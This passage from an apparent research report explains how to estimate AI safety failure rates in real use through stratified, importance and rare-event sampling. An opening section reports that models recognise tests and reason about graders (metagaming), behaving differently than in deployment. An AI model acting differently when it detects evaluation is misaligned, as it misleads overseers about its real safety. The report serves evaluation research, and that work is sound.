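Even if a developer knew how often users sent messages like the challenge prompts, the model might not fail on those messages at the rate measured in the test. A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, concludes that without countermeasures, evaluation awareness undermines what evaluators can infer from tests.

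Suppose the invented assistant recognizes 360 of the 400 prompts as tests and fails on 54 of them (15%), but fails on 26 of the 40 it takes for real use (65%). The total is still 80 failures, or 20%. If the two groups of prompts are otherwise alike, users who sent these same messages would see failures about 65% of the time instead of 20%.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable tests are. They had GPT-5.2 complete six collections of traditional tests, including coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to elicit deception or cheating. Separate runs of GPT-5.2 then read each complete transcript and classified it as a test or real use. These runs labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests often had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the mislabeled real conversations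 came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The team therefore also looked for *metagaming*, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, such as how someone will grade the answer. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of transcripts from the alignment tests and 0.12% of those from real use. In simulated deployments, all the measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

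The six collections did not include OpenAI's challenging prompts, which come from real conversations. Models may therefore find these prompts harder to recognize as tests, and evaluation awareness may explain little of the mismatch in the GPT-5.4 table. Evaluation awareness is a greater concern for invented scenarios, particularly when an agent uses simulated tools.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, although one might expect models to behave better when they know that someone is watching. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and the real cases came from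 Codex logs.

What the models thought the test was for seems to explain the difference. Infobae reports that models heeded the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. In other attempts, they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. Only 22.8% of these attempts succeeded, possibly because the models took the warning for a trick.

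That comparison alone could mislead, because the scenarios that models misread might also be harder. But Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models in an experiment. Telling the models only that this was a test made no significant difference. Stating the correct purpose and stating a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The size of the gap in real use remains uncertain because the test scenarios only approximately matched real cases.

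*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when its reasoning described the prompt as a test of its limits. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a test result too high or too low, and no single correction would suit every test.

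A correction measured on one model may not work for the next one either. OpenAI warned in December 2026 that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. The warning also applies to OpenAI's own simulations if their tool responses contain inconsistencies. Thezvi's newsletter review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If one model recognizes a test more often than another, a difference in their scores may reflect that instead of a difference in safety.

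Developers may also underestimate how often models recognize tests, because they usually detect this from what a model writes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in scenarios designed to provoke misbehavior by agents and found that most almost never mentioned being tested. The paper notes that a model could still act on awareness it does not express. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as described by Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, also considers it possible that models recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

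### Challenge scores as a ranking

A test that gives the wrong failure rate can still rank models correctly. OpenAI compared tests with real use and found that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. But the models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production. The comparison covered only six models, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that a developer could use such a test to choose between candidate models.

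Sheahan and Carroll found much closer agreement between two very different methods. They compared their WildChat ranking of models from several companies with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial multi-turn conversations targeting serious misbehavior, such as deception or undermining human oversight. Across the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

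The paper offers two explanations for why the two methods' rankings agree, but does not settle which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency toward safe behavior that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. In that case, an evaluator could learn about rare, serious failures from common, minor ones. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall scores depend heavily on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily to requests. The two methods would then agree because both measure general quality, and neither ranking would reveal much about the serious failures that Petri was built to find.

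Other features of the comparison could have raised the agreement. Both sets of scores show a similar trend across release dates, and telling old models from new ones is easier than ranking models released at the same time. The WildChat grader was an OpenAI model, which may have favored its own company's models. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with o3 as the grader, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

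Rankings for a single type of failure are less reliable than overall ones. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models separately in each of 18 categories, the average rank correlation between WildChat and real use was only 0.57. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart two models are. Two assistants that fail in 7 and 700 of every 100,000 conversations are ranked the same way as two that fail in 7 and 8.

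### Multiplying a score by prevalence

Outside evaluators have no production data from which to learn a conversion, but they can estimate how often users make each kind of request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of cases passed or failed. They propose multiplying this share by the prevalence of the request in real use:

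calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

This is one term of the sum that makes up the natural rate, with the benchmark supplying the *f* and real conversations supplying the *w*. As an example, Yu and colleagues combined results from the benchmark AIR 2024 with prevalences from WildChat. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism, which makes the two problems look about equally serious. But sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat and violence or extremism 0.79%, so the calibrated frequencies are 1,150 and 120 per 100,000. (A table in the main text of the paper attaches these two results to the wrong categories, while the appendix has them right.)

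The published data for GPT-5.4 allow a rough check of the formula. Multiplying its failure rates on OpenAI's challenging prompts by the WildChat prevalences gives:

| Category | Challenge failure rate | Prevalence in WildChat | Product, per 100,000 | Observed in ChatGPT, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 5.93% | 397 | 110.2 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.79% | 134 | 13.7 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.14% | 8.0 | 39.0 |
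| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.05% | 0.65 | 3.7 |

The products are between about 4 and 10 times too high in the first two categories and about 5 or 6 times too low in the others. Some of the error comes from mismatched definitions, since WildChat's figure for violence also covers extremism and its figure for hate covers toxic content in general. An outside evaluator would face the same errors, because benchmarks and conversation datasets rarely define their categories the same way.

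For the formula to give a natural rate, several assumptions have to hold:

- The benchmark's prompts are as difficult as real requests in the same category. The invented assistant breaks this assumption. Multiplying its 20% by the sensitive subject's 1% share gives 200 failures per 100,000, when the real contribution is 5.
- The conversations used to measure prevalence resemble those of the product's users. Old, public chats like those in WildChat may not.
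- Every answer that is not a refusal is a failure. In practice, a model can respond to a sensitive request safely without refusing it.
- The model behaves the same way in the benchmark as in real use.
- The categories include every kind of request that leads to the failure. The formula would miss the invented assistant's 20 failures outside the sensitive subject.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that data such as WildChat are biased, and say they want to show the effect of prevalence, not to estimate risk precisely. The formula works well for that purpose because it shows that equal refusal rates can correspond to very different numbers of failures.

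They also extend the calculation from failures to money. Their example estimates what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a platform with about 3.65 million queries a year. They multiply the number of queries by four estimates:

- the model's 0.6% failure rate on copyright requests that use known jailbreaks,
- the 1% of WildChat queries that contain a jailbreak,
- a 0.2% chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit or payment, and
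- damages of $31,591.

The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

Some of these numbers are stand-ins. Yu and colleagues had no data on how many jailbreaks concern copyright, so they used the share for all jailbreaks. They got the 0.2% by dividing the number of copyright lawsuits filed in a year by the number of takedown notices. The damages figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, which represents a typical award, but an expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards raise. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high, and the estimate rises to nearly $180,000.

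Errors also multiply along such a chain. If each of the five numbers could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 243 in the worst case, or about 12 if the errors are independent. Yu and colleagues say their figure illustrates orders of magnitude, and they encourage others to substitute better values. The failure rate is the hardest value to improve, because data on prevalence cannot show whether benchmark prompts are as difficult as real requests. An evaluator avoids that problem by taking the difficult cases from real traffic and recording the probability of selecting each one.

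## Combining the two when selection probabilities are known

A developer can sample more heavily where failures are likely and still estimate how often they occur in real use. The extra cases have to come from real use, and the developer has to know each one's chance of being selected to weight the cases and correct for the uneven sampling. For rare failures, the benefit can be smaller than it looks, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from conversations that nobody considered risky.

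### Which cases qualify

Every case in the sampling frame must have a known inclusion probability above zero. The invented assistant's developer could meet this condition by using a classifier to pick out conversations on the sensitive subject, then randomly drawing half of those and 1 in 200 of the rest. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, because any sensitive conversation it misses still has a known 1 in 200 chance of selection. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about grouping a model's answers by the confidence it reports. Even if that confidence is poorly calibrated, the estimate is valid because answers are sampled at random within each group and the results are weighted by group size.

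Hand-written prompts cannot meet the condition because they were never in the sampling frame and so have no inclusion probability. The challenging prompts that Williams and colleagues used come from real use, but a message that earlier models handled well had no chance of selection, even if the new model answers it badly.

For the same reason, user complaints alone do not form a valid sample, but they can be part of one. The developer can include every reported conversation, which gives each an inclusion probability of 1, and add a random sample of the unreported ones.

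If the selection probabilities are unknown, the two groups of cases have to be kept separate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-running conversations, includes 1,227 messages drawn without regard to whether a good answer requires memory, plus 373 found by searching 11,581 others for messages that do require it. The benchmark uses only the first group for rates that describe real traffic, and its data label each message by group.

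### Weighting the sample

Suppose a frame holds 100 conversations, 20 on a sensitive subject and 80 on other subjects. The developer reads 10 of the 20 and finds three failures, then reads 8 of the 80 and finds one. The crude failure rate of 4 out of 18, or 22%, is misleading because more than half the sample comes from one fifth of the conversations.

Statisticians call each such group in a frame a *stratum*. The *stratified estimator* multiplies the failure rate observed in each stratum by that stratum's share of use, then adds the results. If a stratum with share *w* has *x* failures among *n* labeled cases, the estimate is

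*w*₁*x*₁/*n*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂/*n*₂ + …

For the small example, this gives 0.2 × 3/10 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.06 + 0.10, or 16%.

The *inverse-probability estimator*, also called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, reaches the same answer by weighting individual failures. A case's *weight* is 1 divided by its inclusion probability *π*, which is roughly the number of cases in the frame that it stands for. If the frame has *N* cases, the estimate is

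(1/*N*) × (1/*π*₁ + 1/*π*₂ + …)

with one term for each failure in the sample. The developer read half of the sensitive conversations, so each failure there counts as 2. A failure in the other stratum counts as 10. The estimate is (3 × 2 + 1 × 10)/100, again 16%.

The estimator is right on average because a failure with inclusion probability *π* adds 1/*π* to the total with probability *π* and otherwise adds nothing, so its average contribution is 1. A failure with inclusion probability zero never contributes, which is why the condition rules such cases out. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that the two estimators agree whenever the evaluator samples uniformly within each stratum. The estimate is then unbiased for any choice of strata, as long as each stratum gets at least one label.

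A developer can also add an enriched sample to an existing random one. Suppose the developer has a uniform 1% sample and independently draws half of the sensitive conversations. A sensitive conversation can be selected in either draw, so its inclusion probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.5, or 50.5%. The probability for all other conversations remains 1%.

### Ten thousand labels for the invented assistant

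Suppose graders have time to label 10,000 of the assistant's 1,000,000 conversations. A uniform sample would probably contain one failure or none. The developer instead takes 5,000 of the 10,000 sensitive conversations and 5,000 of the 990,000 others. This sample contains about 25 failures, and about 90% of the time all of them are in sensitive conversations.

The crude rate is 25 failures in 10,000 conversations, or 250 per 100,000, which is about 36 times the true rate. Weighting removes this error by counting each sensitive failure as 2, so the 25 failures represent 50 among the month's 1,000,000 conversations, or 5 per 100,000.

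That is still below the true rate of 7 per 100,000, because the sample usually contains none of the 20 failures in other conversations. In the roughly 9% of samples that contain exactly one, its weight of 198 raises the estimate to about 25 per 100,000. The estimates average 7 over all possible samples, but hardly any single estimate is close to 7.

A standard error calculated from the sample would understate the uncertainty. If the 5,000 other conversations contain no failures, the usual formula treats their failure rate as exactly zero, so the 95% interval runs from about 3.6 to 6.4 per 100,000 and excludes the true rate. Under the more realistic rule of three, the other conversations alone could contribute up to 59 failures per 100,000 conversations of all kinds.

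The developer can bound the total by adding the 97.5% upper bounds for each stratum. These are about 7 per 100,000 for the sensitive conversations and 73 for the others, so the upper bound on the total is about 80, with at least 95% confidence. A uniform sample of 10,000 would have given an upper bound of 30 if it contained no failures and 47 if it contained one. The enriched sample is much better for studying failures on the sensitive subject, but it supports a weaker claim about the assistant's overall safety.

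In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested AI scanners that look for flaws such as leaked answers or broken tools. They aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and weighted each transcript by the size of its group divided by the number checked in that group. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed flaws for measuring what share the scanners caught. One scanner caught an estimated 74% of tool failures, with a 95% interval from 42% to 100%.

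### Dividing the labels among strata

The developer can reduce the uncertainty by moving labels from the sensitive conversations to the others. *Proportional allocation* gives each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of use, so the sensitive conversations would get 100 of the 10,000. *Neyman allocation* minimizes the variance of the estimate by giving each stratum labels in proportion to

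*w* √(*f*(1 − *f*))

where *w* is the stratum's share of use and *f* its failure rate. The square root is the standard deviation of a single label. It is about 0.07 for the assistant's sensitive conversations and 0.0045 for the others. Multiplying by the shares of use gives about 0.0007 and 0.0045, so the sensitive conversations should get about 14% of the labels. Their failure rate is about 250 times as high as the rate elsewhere, but the developer should sample them only about 16 times as heavily, because the sampling rate follows the square root of the failure rate.

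In the next table, the last two columns are in failures per 100,000 conversations of all kinds.

| Sensitive conversations labeled | Others labeled | Expected failures found | Standard error of the estimate | Upper bound on the others' contribution if none of them fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (proportional) | 9,900 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 30 |
| 1,370 (Neyman) | 8,630 | 7 | 5.1 | 34 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 25 | 6.3 | 59 |
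| 9,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 14.1 | 296 |

The last design finds the most failures but gives the worst estimate. With the even split, the non-sensitive conversations account for about 99% of the variance, so labeling more sensitive conversations would barely improve the estimate of the natural rate. Proportional allocation is practically no better than a uniform sample.

Even the best division leaves a standard error of 5.1 for a rate of 7. To reduce the standard error to 1, the developer could read all 10,000 sensitive conversations and about 165,000 others, whereas a uniform sample would need about 412,000 conversations. Knowing about the sensitive subject therefore reduces the reading by a little over half. The reduction would be larger without the 20 failures in the other conversations.

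Neyman allocation also requires failure rates that the developer doesn't have yet. A small pilot sample can supply estimates, but *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that noise in a small pilot can make the resulting allocation less efficient than a balanced one. Rare failures make this worse, because a pilot of 500 other conversations would contain no failures 99% of the time. Their estimated failure rate would then be zero, and the formula would give them no more labels.

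Liu and colleagues guard against this by adding a constant to each stratum's estimated standard deviation. They ask a smaller model each test question ten times, then use how much its answers disagree both to form the strata and to estimate the standard deviations. On four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. In a separate comparison, its average squared error was 83.7% of that from uniform sampling, compared with 82.8% for ideal Neyman allocation and 91.4% for proportional allocation.

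Their constant of 0.75 would not suit the invented assistant, because it is far larger than the assistant's standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.0045. With it, the sensitive conversations would get about 109 labels, almost the same as under proportional allocation. For rare failures, the constant has to be much smaller, or the developer can reserve a fixed share of labels for the strata that look safe.

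The best allocation also depends on what the estimate is for. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate, but according to *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), it can assign few labels to the prompts that matter most for deciding on an update.

### Sampling by a risk score

A developer can give every conversation its own inclusion probability instead of forming a few strata. In *importance sampling*, a classifier gives each conversation a risk score, and conversations with higher scores are more likely to be sampled. The inverse-probability estimator corrects for these unequal probabilities. The developer must save each conversation's inclusion probability at the time of the draw, because a later version of the classifier would give different scores.

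The method becomes unstable when the classifier gives a very low score to a conversation that contains a failure. If the draws are independent, the variance of the estimated number of failures is

(1/*π*₁ − 1) + (1/*π*₂ − 1) + …

with one term for every failure in the frame, including those that the sample misses. Under the even split of labels, each of the 50 sensitive failures adds 1 and each of the 20 others adds 197. The total is 3,990, which gives a standard error of 63 failures in 1,000,000 conversations, the 6.3 per 100,000 in the table above.

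Suppose one of the 70 failures instead has an inclusion probability of 1 in 100,000. It would add 99,999 to the variance and by itself raise the standard error to more than 30 per 100,000. Nearly every sample would miss this failure, so the developer would see no sign of the problem. If a sample did include it, it would count as 100,000 failures and add 10 percentage points to the estimated rate.

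Including some uniformly drawn cases limits how much the unexpected failure can add to the variance. If the developer uses 5,000 of the 10,000 labels on conversations drawn uniformly at random, every conversation has at least a 0.5% chance of inclusion, so no weight can exceed 200 and the failure adds at most 199 to the variance. But the developer then has only half as many labels to assign by score, which can roughly double the weights of conversations that the classifier rated as risky.

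Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in an existing method that weights each test question individually. The smaller model that chose the questions was sometimes confident where the tested model was not. The few such questions in the sample had large enough weights to dominate the result, and the method did no better than uniform sampling. Using a better score did not solve the problem, so they switched to strata, in which every case has the same weight.

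The best score also depends on whether the evaluator wants to find failures or estimate their rate. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing test cases on 17 models that classify computer code. Scores based on a model's uncertainty helped find failures early, while scores based on its internal representations gave more robust estimates of accuracy. Results varied substantially across tasks and models.

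### Combining strata with scores

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a combination of the two methods at Amazon. They divided cases into strata, allocated labels to each stratum in proportion to its size, and sampled by score within each one. They tested it on six datasets with classifier error rates from 0.44% to 18.9%.

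The next table gives some of their results as efficiency relative to uniform random sampling. An efficiency of 9 means the average squared error was one ninth as large, so uniform sampling would need roughly nine times as many labels for the same precision.

| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
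| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (handwritten digits) | 3.78% | 80 | Not listed | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR10 (images) | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The combination beat uniform sampling in every row, including the breast cancer data, where the score alone did slightly worse than random. It did worse than the score alone on Digits with 80 labels, CIFAR10 with 750 and the proprietary data with 2,500. The last two differences are well within the margin of error, as is the combination's advantage over the score alone on MNIST. On MNIST with 1,400 labels, a form of score-based sampling that adjusted its probabilities after the first labels came in reached an efficiency of 12.8, compared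 with 9.3 for the combination. An adaptive version of sampling by strata alone reached only 1.07.

The combination can do worse than using the score alone, and one reason is that it fixes each stratum's number of labels in advance. A good score used alone would give a risky stratum extra labels, but proportional allocation prevents this. For the invented assistant, the sensitive conversations would get only 100 of the 10,000 labels, however high their scores.

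These efficiencies may also be higher than a developer would get for rare AI failures. The lowest error rate in the study, 0.44%, is over 60 times the assistant's natural rate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also tried several strengths of score weighting and show representative configurations, whereas a developer has to choose the weighting before seeing any labels.

### Searching for cases that fail

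If no useful risk score exists, an evaluator can try to learn one from the failures. Kim and colleagues did this with nine templates for math word problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers. They tested three fairly small models and counted a failure when the majority vote over several answers to a problem was wrong.

The failures turned out to be concentrated in a few versions. In a problem about colored juggling balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. This concentration is what makes the search worthwhile. Kim and colleagues used the *cross-entropy method*, which works as follows:

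1. Draw problems with every name and number equally likely, and record which ones the model fails.
2. Make the names and numbers that appear in failed problems more likely in the next draw, after weighting the failures to correct for how they were drawn.
3. Repeat this for ten rounds, changing the probabilities only partway each time.
4. Mix in 10%, 30% or 50% of uniformly drawn problems, so that no weight becomes too large.
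5. Estimate the failure rate by weighting each failure by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the learned distribution.

For most combinations of model and template, the method needed less than half as many problems as uniform sampling to get an equally narrow interval. The largest reduction was by a factor of 156, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. On another template, where the same model failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were more spread out, the method needed almost as many problems as uniform sampling.

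The paper excludes combinations with too few failures to estimate, so the results don't show how well the search works when failures are hardest to find. The savings are also based on the best settings for each interval width, chosen from those whose intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. Choosing settings this way requires an accurate reference value for each failure rate, which Kim and colleagues had but an evaluator facing an unknown rate would not.

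The search would be harder with real conversations. A template makes every version and its probability known in advance. Real users' messages don't come from a template, so the developer would have to choose among recorded conversations by features such as subject and length. The search also can't improve after a round without failures. If it began with 10,000 random conversations from the invented assistant, the first round would contain no failures about half the time. Once it found some, most likely on the sensitive subject, it would concentrate on that subject and sample the other 20 failures less often. Only the uniformly drawn cases would guarantee those 20 a reasonable chance of selection.

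### How online platforms measure harmful content

Social media companies already use these methods to measure how often people see posts that break their rules. Pinterest draws a new sample every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe weighting each post by its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, which keeps every post's chance of selection above zero. In three policy areas, the share of violating posts was 6 to 11.4 times as high in these samples as in samples weighted by views alone. The same sample also provides separate estimates by country, age of post or part of the site, because the weights remain valid within each group.

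A simulation in the same paper shows that relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise. With 10,000 labels and a violation rate of about 0.5%, using the score narrowed the interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few posts with very large weights dominated each estimate. The small constant met the formal condition but was too small to keep the weights moderate.

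A less accurate score did much less harm. When the simulated score was worse at separating violations from other posts, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the intervals widened by 27% to 63%. Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check how precise its published method is in practice.

Meta also uses stratified sampling for some kinds of violation on Facebook and Instagram. If people saw more violations in Groups than in the main feed, for example, it would sample views in Groups at a higher rate. For the rarest violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit, because its samples contain too few examples for a precise estimate. Its measurements cover the parts of the two platforms that account for more than 90% of views. They exclude private messages, and weighting cannot correct for this omission.

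Stratified sampling could also make legal reporting requirements easier to meet. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes that platforms use it to report recall, the share of violating content that their moderation catches, under the European Union's law on online platforms. Estimating recall from a plain random sample could burden companies disproportionately, because most posts reviewers read would break no rules.

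## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

Sampling risky conversations more heavily helps only if the sampling frame contains some failures. A month of the invented assistant's traffic would probably contain no examples of a one-in-10-million failure. To estimate such a rate, the developer has to use information from answers that did not fail, such as how close each prompt came to causing a failure.

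### Rare prompts and rare answers

A failure can be rare because few users send the prompt that causes it, or because a common prompt causes it only once in many answers. Suppose the assistant has one failure of each type:

| | Rare prompt | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations that contain the prompt | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 100 |
| Elicitation probability | 80% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Natural rate | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
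| Chance that 1,000,000 conversations contain the prompt | 12% | Almost 100% |

The developer can find the second failure by generating more answers to prompts it already has. A month's traffic includes about 10,000 conversations with the common prompt, and 100 new answers to each would contain about 10 failures. Extra answers won't reveal the first failure in the 88% of months when nobody sends the rare prompt. The developer has to search for that prompt, but once it finds it, one or two answers will expose the problem.

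The two failures also need different remedies. Training the assistant on the rare prompt, or blocking requests like it, could remove nearly all failures of the first type. Blocking the common prompt would turn away 1% of conversations to prevent one failure per 10 million, so it would make more sense to check answers before users see them. A person who knows the rare prompt can also cause the failure deliberately on most attempts, while a person using the common prompt would need about 100,000 attempts on average.

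*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found many rare harmful answers when it tested open-weight models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most probable next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each, 74.0% of the requests had at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the answers counted as harmful may be grading errors. With 10,000 answers per request, a grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would make 63% of requests appear to fail even if every answer were harmless.

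Research on rare prompts has mostly used much smaller models. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied models with one to four layers that always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). They estimated how often random inputs would make a model choose one particular token, at rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Earlier methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and gave an estimate of zero. Another method uses the model's internal activations and avoids zeros, but it tends to overestimate the rate.

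Parulekar and Liu's method breaks the rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat the best earlier method on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the method that overestimates could do better. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer that method, because an underestimate could hide a serious failure.

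### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be in a set much larger than the one tested. The method works as follows:

1. Draw *m* prompts at random and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each. This takes many answers per prompt, or a direct calculation if the failure is one specific text.
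2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p* and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Estimate how rare each of the ten highest scores is. The share *S* of prompts that score at least as high as the *i*-th highest is about *i*/(*m* + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log *S* = *aψ* + *b*.
5. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*. The score that one prompt in *n* exceeds is *ψ*ₙ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.
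6. Convert this score back to a probability, *p*ₙ = exp(−exp(−*ψ*ₙ)), which is the forecast for the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts.

(Jones and colleagues print *b* with the opposite sign in the fifth step, but their derivation leads to the formula given here.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values. The highest values in large samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which log *S* falls in a nearly straight line at high scores.

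Suppose the invented assistant's developer tests 1,000 random conversations for a new failure and estimates these ten highest elicitation probabilities, in failures per 100,000 answers: 100, 61, 45, 36, 30, 26, 23, 20, 18 and 17. The fitted line has *a* = −10.0 and *b* = −26.2. For 100,000 conversations, log *n* is 11.5, so

*ψ*ₙ = −(11.5 − 26.2)/(−10.0) = −1.47

*p*ₙ = exp(−exp(1.47)) = 1.3%

The riskiest prompt among 100,000 should therefore fail about 13 times as often as the riskiest among the 1,000 tested. The forecast depends heavily on a few observations. The last column shows what happens if the highest value is 200 per 100,000 instead of 100:

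| Forecast | Highest observed value 100 | Highest observed value 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest of 10,000 prompts | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Riskiest of 100,000 prompts | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Riskiest of 1,000,000 prompts | 3% | 9% |
| Share of prompts that fail at least one time in ten | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 1.5 million |

Doubling one observation makes prompts that fail at least one time in ten look about 40 times as common.

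Many failures can occur even when the forecast for the riskiest prompt is low. The ten probabilities above add up to 0.00376, so one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would produce at least 0.00376 failures on average. At the same rate, 1,000,000 conversations would produce about four failures, even if no single prompt failed more than 3% of the time. Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one failure can be high when every prompt has a low elicitation probability.

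### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each substance. The team fitted lines to data from between 100 and 1,000 prompts and used them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were that accurate.

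The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. In forecasts for 10,000 prompts, starting from 1,000 prompts instead of 100 reduced the average error from a factor of about 140 to about 19. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

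These tests used Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their base models, all now old. In most tests, the team calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less compute than grading thousands of answers but misses other harmful wording. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled answers repeatedly and counted those that contained the keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would have an elicitation probability above 50% in 75% of cases.

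Later results were less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, a forecast extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this example to show a large error, but eight of the 40 test sets for the same model had even larger underestimates.

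Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. Chance affects the ten highest scores, and the usual way of assigning their rarity tends to make the forecast too high. The line may also curve beyond the tested prompts, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The test may also lack a rare kind of prompt that users will eventually send, which makes the forecast too low. In the worked example, the line puts the failure rate of the riskiest of 8 million prompts at about 6%. If one prompt in 8 million failed 80% of the time, the 1,000 tested conversations would almost certainly not include it, and their scores would not show that the forecast was wrong.

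No forecaster can predict risks that leave no trace in common prompts, so Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 without making the model riskier. On the toxic WildChat prompts, minimal changes to one small model typically reduced the error by a factor of about 3.

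### The forecast applies only to similar prompts

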